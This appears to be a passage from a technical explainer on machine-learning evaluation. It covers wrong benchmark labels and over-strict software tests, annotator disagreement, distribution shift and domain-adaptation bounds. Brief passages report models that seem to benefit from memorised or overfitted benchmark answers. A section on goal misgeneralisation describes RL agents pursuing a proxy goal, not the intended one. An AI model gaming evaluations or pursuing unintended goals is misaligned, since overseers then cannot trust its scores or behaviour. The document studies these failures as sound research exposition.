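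The floor is the chance that a very weak model matches the key, and the ceiling is the chance that a very strong one does. Suppose weak models match the key of a two-option question half the time. If strong models match it 90% of the time, the question is probably sound, but if they match it only 10% of the time, the key is probably wrong. Land and Bikel fitted two curves to each question, one with the ceiling set at 1 and one with it set at 0, and ranked the questions by how much better the second curve fitted.

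They applied this to 114 models and 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks. With subjective questions excluded, GPT-5.4 judged 95% of the 200 most suspicious labels to be wrong, based on the combined judgments of several strong models. This check is not independent, because the method itself looks for labels that disagree with strong models' answers. Removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 models hardly changed the ranking, but the others may share its errors. Strong models sometimes give the same plausible but wrong answer, and the method cannot distinguish this from a wrong label. Land and Bikel therefore treat the flagged questions as a list for people to review.

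Some of the errors came from earlier benchmarks whose labels nobody had rechecked. Others came from mechanical rules for deciding which of two responses is better. In one flagged question, both responses correctly gave an angle as 37 degrees, but the benchmark counted only one as right. That response was a short paragraph, and the other was written in numbered steps.

The audit also found a model that seemed to benefit from wrong labels. On questions about which response people would prefer, the reward model Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with 78% of the flagged labels, compared with 38% for other reward models. On a test with 5% wrong labels, that difference would add two percentage points to the model's score. Land and Bikel suggest that its developers may have trained it on benchmark data or tuned it too closely to the benchmark. They could not tell which, because the training data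 are not public.

### Software tests that reject correct programs

Programming benchmarks use hidden tests instead of labels. In SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software tasks mentioned earlier, a model receives a description of a problem in a public Python project and has to change the code to fix it. The benchmark grades the change with tests that programmers wrote to check the original human fix, not every possible fix. Three engineers reviewed each task before the benchmark's release in 2024.

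OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required particular implementation details. For example, one task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, but its tests import a function called get_annotation, which is not mentioned in the description, so a working fix without a function of that name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the description, and a further 5.1% had other problems.

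The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, which were not a random sample of the benchmark. It amounts to 82 flawed tasks, or 16.4% of the 500. If every other task were sound and nobody could pass the flawed ones, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 flawed tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an unmentioned parameter called edit_only, and the model's written reasoning included a recollection of the software version that had introduced it. As with wrong labels, memorising the original answer earns marks that a correct independent solution does not. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which gives an earlier estimate of 5–10% faulty tasks, now marks the benchmark as flawed.

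In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) estimated how many of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified have overly strict tests. They gave each task's description and tests to two language models and flagged the task if both predicted that some reasonable, correct fix would fail. This procedure flagged 89% of the tasks whose tests human reviewers had found too strict and 4% of the tasks known to be fine. Across the whole benchmark, it flagged 23% of tasks. The 30 best submissions solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others.

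Hard tasks might be flagged just because they are hard, so Aggarwal and Hu had a language model loosen the suspect tests and reran 2,186 failed solutions, of which 61% then passed. Loosening any test makes more solutions pass, so they also made the same model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed solutions passed. Counting every newly passing solution as correct would add 33 to 60 solved tasks to each of the 30 submissions and change the rank of 28 of them. These figures are upper limits because some loosened tests also accept wrong solutions.

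The original tests can be too weak as well. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes stronger tests that rejected 19.78% of the 11,041 solutions that the original tests had accepted from 30 leading systems. The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. Because tests that are too strict lower scores and weak tests raise them, a plausible overall score may combine large errors in both directions.

SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark, had the same problems. OpenAI had recommended it as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after estimating that about 30% of its tasks were broken (OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*). The best pass rate was already 80.3%, so if that estimate is right, the leading model must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Weak tests can explain some of those passes, but other tests require a wrong answer. *SWE-Bench Pro is even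 worse* describes one that expects "false" when a program checks that 3 is not among the numbers 5, 3.14159 and 4. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a repaired set of 642 tasks, 23 engineers spent 404 hours reviewing suspected faults, and then someone who had not seen the original solution solved each repaired task again.

### Scoring an item with a 3–2 split

Each question so far has had a correct answer that careful checking could find, but competent people disagree about other questions, and checking does not settle them. Suppose five people judge whether a comment is sexist. Ann, Bea and Cal answer yes, and Dev and Eli answer no. An evaluator can compare a model's prediction with the majority label, with the 60% share of yes answers, or with each person's answer.

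| Prediction | Majority label (yes) | Squared distance from 0.6 | Errors on the five people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes for everyone | Right | 0.16 | 2 |
| No for everyone | Wrong | 0.36 | 3 |
| 60% chance of yes for everyone | Right | 0 | 2 (if rounded to yes) |
| Yes for Ann, Bea and Cal, no for Dev and Eli | Right | 0 | 0 |
| Yes for Cal, Dev and Eli, no for Ann and Bea | Right | 0 | 4 |

The majority score measures whether the model gives the more common answer. This suits a moderator who must either remove the comment or leave it up. The distance from 0.6 measures how well the model predicts how divided people are, which would help someone decide which comments need a second opinion. The count of individual errors measures how well it predicts what a particular person will say, which a personal content filter must do. The prediction in the last row gets the majority and the split exactly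 right but is wrong about four of the five people.

The choice of score can change which model ranks first. *What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026) cites a 2023 competition on sexist tweets, with six annotators per tweet, in which the team that ranked first against the majority labels ranked only 14th to 16th against the distribution of annotators' labels. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer, 2025) uses both scores on 300 TikTok posts. It scores questions on which annotators mostly agreed, such as whether a post is political, against the majority label, and the other questions against the distribution. Larger models usually did best on the first group of questions, but on the second group a medium-sized Gemma model matched or beat the largest one on five of six measures.

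Those distribution scores were poor in absolute terms. A model that always gave a probability of 0.5 would have an average squared distance of at most 0.25. All six models scored between 0.26 and 0.38 on whether a post was mainly meant to entertain, which is worse than always guessing 0.5.

A panel of five is also a small sample of opinion. If 60% of a large population would answer yes, about 32% of such panels would have a majority for no. Even a model that correctly gave 0.6 would be marked wrong against those majorities, and the squared difference between its output and the share of the panel answering yes would average 0.048 across all panels.

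### One correct label or several

A single label is easiest to justify when the answer to a question does not depend on who is asked. If people disagree, then someone is mistaken or the question is badly written, and the label should be corrected or the question rewritten. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach to multiple-choice tests, checking 12 benchmarks against 19 rules that teachers use for exams, including the rule that a question should have exactly one right answer. Models scored lower on questions that broke several rules, and removing flawed questions changed the models' rankings more than removing questions at random did. Rewriting can introduce new faults. When language models wrote additional options for one popular benchmark, some of the options that were meant to be wrong were correct.

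Bazaid and Zubiaga provide good evidence that disagreement over judgments such as whether a comment is sexist is not just carelessness. They collected 6,731 comments in three Arabic dialects, each labelled by three native speakers, who disagreed on 34.1% of them. On comments with a clear answer, each annotator was right at least 95.3% of the time, and when the same comment came up again, they repeated their earlier answer 93.4% of the time on average. Yet one of the Moroccan annotators called 33.2% of the comments sexist and another 55.3%, a lasting difference that a majority label hides.

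Majority scores can also hide differences between models that would matter to a moderator. On the same data, GPT-5.6 Terra and a smaller Arabic model scored similarly against the majority labels, at 0.799 and 0.771 on a scale from 0 to 1. But GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly flagged comments such as religious advice about modest dress, while smaller Arabic models missed indirect sexism.

If some labels are mistakes, keeping them all is another way of rewarding a model for copying errors. If Dev and Eli had misread the comment, a model would get the best distribution score by giving their misreading a probability of 40%. *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid this by estimating how reliable each annotator is. It assumes that every response has one true level of quality and gives credit according to the probability of each level. Suppose a model's answer is equally likely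 to be right or wrong before five people judge it independently, and three call it correct and two call it incorrect. If each person is right 80% of the time, the answer gets a credit of 0.8. If the three who call it correct are right only 60% of the time and the other two 95%, it gets about 0.01.

That is a sensible way to combine experts and novices on a factual question. If the Moroccan annotators have different standards, though, it is the wrong method because it would treat some of those standards as errors. The people running a test therefore have to decide which assumption fits. Publishing every annotator's answers lets others calculate the score under a different assumption, which they can't do from the majority labels alone.

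## Using a function where the sample never reached

Even with perfect labels, a test set estimates the risk only for the distribution its examples came from. People often use the function where the distribution is different, for example after a hospital buys a new scanner or a program gains users in another country. This difference from the distribution that produced the sample is called a distribution shift. In a covariate shift, only the distribution of inputs changes, and the probability of each label for a given input stays the same.

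Suppose this happens to the five-input example.

| Input | Probability when sampling | Probability in use | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| b | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| c | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| d | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| e | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 |

Both of the functions with an empirical risk of 0.125 predict 1 on a, which now adds 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 to their risk. One of them also predicts 1 on e, which adds another 0.5. The change in distribution therefore raises that function's risk from 0.20 to 0.55 and lowers the other's from 0.10 to 0.05.

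### Missed by chance or impossible to draw

Each draw has a 0.1 probability of being e, so eight draws miss it 43% of the time and 44 draws miss it less than 1% of the time. But suppose e stands for photographs taken at night and the camera worked only by day. Then e lies outside the support of the sampling distribution, and no number of draws will include it. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a program trained on lung scans from before 2019, which may miss abnormalities due to COVID-19 because no earlier scan could have shown them.

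The sample alone does not show which of the two cases applies. After 10,000 draws without e, one can be 95% confident that the probability of drawing e is at most 0.0003, but its probability in use could still be 0.5. More data reduces the missing mass, but not the share of future inputs that the sampling process excludes. Finding out about those inputs requires knowing how the data were collected.

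### Importance weighting

If the probabilities in the table are known, old examples can be used to estimate the new risk. Write p(x) for the probability of input x when sampling, q(x) for its probability in use, and L(x) for the function's expected loss on it. Under covariate shift, L(x) is the same in both settings, so

risk in use = Σ q(x) L(x) = Σ p(x) × (q(x)/p(x)) × L(x).

The last sum is the average, under the sampling distribution, of the loss multiplied by q(x)/p(x), a ratio called the importance weight. For any function fixed in advance, averaging the weighted losses over the sample therefore gives an unbiased estimate of that sum.

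The second step divides by p(x), so every input that occurs in use must have had some chance of being sampled. If e could not be drawn, its weight would be 0.5/0, which is undefined. The weighted average would then cover only the other four inputs and have an expected value of 0.05 for both functions, although one of them has a risk of 0.55.

Large weights make the estimate unreliable even when the condition holds. In the sample of eight, the weighted loss is 0.5/8 = 0.0625 for both functions, because e is absent. In fresh samples, each draw of e adds 5/8 to the estimate for the function that predicts 1 there. About 43% of samples contain no e and give an estimate of about 0.06 on average. Another 38% contain one e and give at least 0.625, and the rest give at least 1.25, which is impossible for an error rate. The estimates average exactly 0.55, but their variance is nine times that of an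 ordinary test on eight examples from the new distribution.

Larger samples have the same problem with rarer inputs. Suppose an input has a probability of 1 in 10,000 when sampling and 0.1 in use, so its weight is 1,000. A sample of 10,000 misses it 37% of the time. If the function always errs on it, the input should add 0.1 to the estimate, but it adds 0, 0.1, 0.2 or more, depending on how often it occurs in the sample.

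*A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) describes a guarantee for classifiers trained with importance weights. The guarantee depends on the sample size, the complexity of the classifier and the Rényi divergence between the distributions. One version of this divergence is the logarithm of the average squared weight. The average squared weight is 1 without a shift and 2.8 in the five-input example, and the single rare input in the previous paragraph would bring it above 100.

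### The domain adaptation bound

Weights are hard to estimate for photographs or text, where almost every input is unique, but they aren't needed if the shift is small enough. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves that a function whose risk is within ε/2 of the best in its class stays within ε of the best after the shift, provided the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new distributions is at most ε²/8. A divergence that small can change any function's risk by at most ε/4, so the gap between a function's risk and the best risk can grow by at most ε/2. For ε = 0.1, the limit on the divergence is 0.00125. The divergence in the five-input example is 0.39, far too large for the theorem to apply.

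A bound that Shai Ben-David and co-authors published in 2010 has no such limit. For every function h in a hypothesis class,

risk of h in use ≤ risk of h when sampling + D + λ.

Labelled examples from the old distribution give an estimate of the first term. D measures the shift in inputs that the class can detect. Two functions in the class may disagree at different rates in use and when sampling, and D is the largest difference between those rates over all pairs. Most papers write D as half of the "HΔH-divergence". The last term, λ, is the joint error, the lowest sum of the two risks that any single function in the class achieves.

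*Model Transferability With Responsive Decision Subjects* (2021) sets out the main steps of the proof. Let g be the function that achieves λ. Whenever h is wrong, either g is wrong too or the two disagree. The risk of h in use is therefore at most g's risk in use plus their rate of disagreement in use. That rate exceeds their rate of disagreement when sampling by at most D. Two functions with binary outputs can disagree only if one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement when sampling is at most the sum of their risks there. The two risks of g add up to λ, so the risk of h in use is at most its risk when sampling plus D plus λ.

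| Class and function | Risk when sampling | D | λ | Bound | Risk in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 32 functions, 1 on e | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| All 32 functions, 0 on e | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Two constant functions, always 1 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.95 | 1.35 | 0.65 |

The two constant functions disagree on every input, so a shift can't change how often they disagree, and D is zero. But neither function predicts well under both distributions, so λ is very large. A small D alone therefore doesn't guarantee that a function will predict well after a shift.

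A large λ also means that a function with low risk when sampling must have high risk in use. The two risks of any function in the class add up to at least λ, so a function with a risk of r when sampling has a risk of at least λ − r in use. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) says that if the joint error is too large, a classifier trained on the old distribution can never be approximately correct on the new one.

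Unlabelled inputs from the new distribution help to estimate D, but λ depends on their labels. Suppose that e, which always has label 0 during sampling, always has label 1 in use. The inputs are the same as before, so D is still 0.40, but λ rises from 0.15 to 0.25 and the two functions swap their risks of 0.55 and 0.05.

Some methods try to reduce D by training a network to produce features that look alike under both distributions. This can increase λ, for instance if the network matches daytime cats with night-time dogs. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites a finding that the features learned by one well-known method of this kind had a much higher joint error than those of an ordinary pretrained network.

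### When the labelling rule changes

Goldwasser and colleagues note that laws about illegal images can change, and the same image then needs a different label. Importance weighting does not protect against this, because the weights depend only on how common the inputs are. If the inputs are as common as before, every weight is 1 and the weighting changes nothing.

Pooling old and new data turns such a change into conflicting labels. Suppose the correct label of b changes from 1 to 0, and someone combines 900 old examples with 100 new ones. The pool then has about 180 copies of b with label 1 and 20 with label 0, so the function with the fewest errors predicts 1 for b. It is wrong on about 10% of the copies of b, both in the pool and in a test set drawn at random from it, but it will be wrong on every future b.

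The pooled labels look the same as labels with 10% random errors. The majority label would be right if the errors were random, but here it is wrong, and adding more old examples only strengthens it. If people know when the rule changed, they can remove the conflict by adding a variable that records whether each example came before or after the change. Adding the date itself is less useful because every future date is outside the support of the sample.

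### Equal held-out scores, different functions

The two functions in the running example have the same empirical risk because the sample does not include e. Ordinary held-out tests similarly fail to distinguish between some of the functions a large model could learn. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different functions with about the same held-out performance. Arbitrary details, such as the random numbers used to start training, determine which one it returns.

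One of their examples is a standard model of epidemics with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow exponentially at a rate of β − 1/D, so early data determine only this difference. A growth rate of 0.1 a day fits β = 0.2 with D = 10 as well as it fits β = 0.6 with D = 2. About 15% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case, and about 1.5% in the second.

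They also trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image network, on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. A second group of 30 copies of a larger network, BiT, started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in their final training. They then stress-tested both groups on corrupted images and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings. The table gives the average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

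| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

Two copies of ResNet-50 would typically differ in accuracy by about 0.1 points on standard images and nearly three points on pixelated ones. A copy's accuracy on standard images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on corrupted ones. On ObjectNet the copies had similar accuracy, but any two gave different answers on 51% of the images, compared with 16% on ImageNet.

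Even so, the random seed explains only a small part of the drop in accuracy. Pixelation lowered ResNet-50's average accuracy by 56 points, and every copy lost most of that amount. D'Amour and colleagues separate underspecification from structural failures, in which the best function for the training distribution is a bad one to use. For example, doctors had drawn ink marks around suspicious skin lesions in some training photographs. The marks helped to predict cancer in the training data, but they would be missing if the program were used before a doctor examined the patient.

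The medical results were similar but less certain. Ten copies of a program for detecting diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera absent from training, although there were only 287 such images. Two copies had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar types of camera but clearly differed on the new one.

### Shifts in requests to language models

These networks date from 2020 or earlier. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, ran a controlled experiment on language models, using requests that people had sent to OpenAI's models in 2023 and 2024. They fine-tuned three open models, Llama 3 8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5, on requests from one period, group of users or place. They tested each model on requests from a different period, group or place, and compared its responses with those of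 a model trained on the same kind of requests as the test. GPT-4o judged which response was better. In the table, lower similarity scores mean a larger shift, and random samples of the same requests score 0.96.

| What changed | Similarity of requests | Comparisons lost | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| Group of users | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

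Their headline figure, an average loss of 73%, is a share of comparisons, not a fall in accuracy, so a small but consistent difference in quality could produce it.

The similarity of the requests did not predict the harm well. Requests from different groups of users were slightly more alike than requests from different periods, but the models lost twice as often in the tests across user groups as in the tests over time. The experiment's design may explain part of this. In the tests over time, the rival's training data covered the earlier months as well as the later ones, so both models had learned from similar requests, which was not true in the tests across user groups. Heavy users also tend to send the same template repeatedly, which may have given some rivals near-copies of the test requests. The experiment is good evidence that the source of the training requests matters, but it does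 not show how much worse the answers became.

### An agent that learned a different goal

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent takes actions, and training adjusts it to earn more reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end earned the same reward.

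When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and continued to the end of the level. It still handled the obstacles competently, so they call this goal misgeneralisation rather than a failure of ability. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the failure much rarer. Without such levels, the reward did not distinguish between seeking the coin and heading for the end of the level.

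In another of their experiments, an agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. That is a mistake if the designer wanted lines rather than yellow things, but the training reward is consistent with either goal.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether such choices are at least predictable. They trained 108 agents in mazes to reach an object of a particular shape and colour, then trained most of them on a second object. Each agent later faced all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects. For each agent, they fitted a score to every object, so that the chance of choosing one object over another depended on the difference between their scores. The scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs left out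 of the fitting.

The agents therefore behaved quite consistently in situations that training had not settled. Features of the first object usually kept some of their value after training on the second. Shape tended to matter more than colour, the reverse of what happened in the choice between the gem and the line. A preference found in one set-up may therefore not hold in another.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training an agent to minimise its largest regret on any level, rather than to maximise its average reward. Regret on a level is the best possible reward minus the reward the agent gets. Suppose the coin is somewhere unusual in one level out of 1,000. An agent that ignores the coin there loses only about 0.1% of the average reward, so training that nearly maximises the average may never correct it. Under the regret objective, the loss on that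 level counts in full. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation can occur under the average-reward objective but not under the regret objective. In its experiments, regret-based methods were more robust but did not always find the ideal behaviour. They also need training levels on which the two goals differ.

### Abstaining on doubtful inputs

If a function's output on some inputs is arbitrary, it may be better to give none. Abstaining gained nothing in the theory of partial concept classes, where an undefined prediction counts as an error. Goldwasser and colleagues count refusals separately. Their learner has labelled examples from the old distribution and unlabelled inputs from the new one, and it works as follows:

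1. Fit a function h to the labelled examples.
2. Look for another function in the class that agrees with h on the old inputs but disagrees with it on many of the new ones.
3. Refuse to predict wherever the two disagree.
4. Repeat the search on the remaining inputs until it finds no such function.

Suppose that the sampling process cannot produce e and, for simplicity, that a always has label 1. Half of the new inputs are e, and some function agrees with h on a, b, c and d but not on e. The learner therefore refuses to predict on e and makes no errors on the rest.

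The guarantee holds for any two distributions and any class of finite VC dimension, provided that some function in the class is always right. With enough examples and high probability,

refusal rate on old inputs + error rate on new inputs ≤ ε.

This limits refusals only on the old distribution. On the new one, the refusal rate can be higher by up to the total variation distance, which is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any set of inputs. If their supports do not overlap, the distance is 1 and the learner may refuse every input from the new distribution.

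The learner also needs a batch of new inputs before it can decide which to refuse, because the new distribution may concentrate on one ordinary-looking input that h gets wrong, and the learner could detect this only from the unusual number of copies. It needs more examples too, because for VC dimension d and n examples, ε shrinks as √(d/n) instead of d/n, ignoring logarithmic factors, and no method can do better. With d = 20 and n = 10,000, √(d/n) is about 0.045 and d/n is 0.002. If the best function has an error rate of 0.01 under both distributions, no learner can guarantee a total rate of errors and refusals below the order of √0.01, or 0.1.

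Refusals can also mostly affect one group of people. Goldwasser and colleagues mention commercial programs that classified gender from photographs and did badly on darker-skinned faces. They recommend collecting more varied data in such cases, or not using machine learning.

### Testing for a shift first

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, let the learner accept or reject the new distribution as a whole. The learner has the same two kinds of data. With high probability, it must accept if the old and new inputs have the same distribution, and its function must have an error rate of at most ε on the new distribution whenever it accepts.

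One of their tests compares moments, which are averages of products of up to k features. If the moments of the new inputs are close to those of the old distribution, the learner fits a polynomial of degree k to the labelled examples and uses its sign as the prediction. This works because the squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so its average depends only on moments. When the moments match, two polynomials that are close on the old inputs are therefore also close on the new ones. The proof applies this to the fitted polynomial and to others that closely approximate the true function from above and below.

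These guarantees make no assumption about the new inputs, but they require the old ones to follow particular distributions, such as a normal distribution or uniformly random bits. They also cover only certain classes, such as linear classifiers and decision trees. For some other classes, learning with a test for shift takes much longer than ordinary learning. One is the class of monotone functions, where changing a feature from 0 to 1 never changes the output from 1 to 0. With d features, known methods learn this class in time that grows roughly as 2 to the power √d, but Klivans and colleagues prove that any learner that also tests for shift needs time exponential in d.

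If no function is perfect under both distributions, the guaranteed error rises to a multiple of λ plus ε, and provably no learner can avoid this dependence on λ. The test can therefore fail to detect a change in the labelling rule that makes the predictions very inaccurate.

The test may also reject a harmless shift, since it is only required to accept when the inputs have not shifted at all. In the five-input example, comparing frequencies would show that the share of e had risen from 0.1 to 0.5, so the learner would reject. For the function that predicts 0 on e, the shift halves the risk from 0.10 to 0.05, but the learner would need labels for e to find that out.
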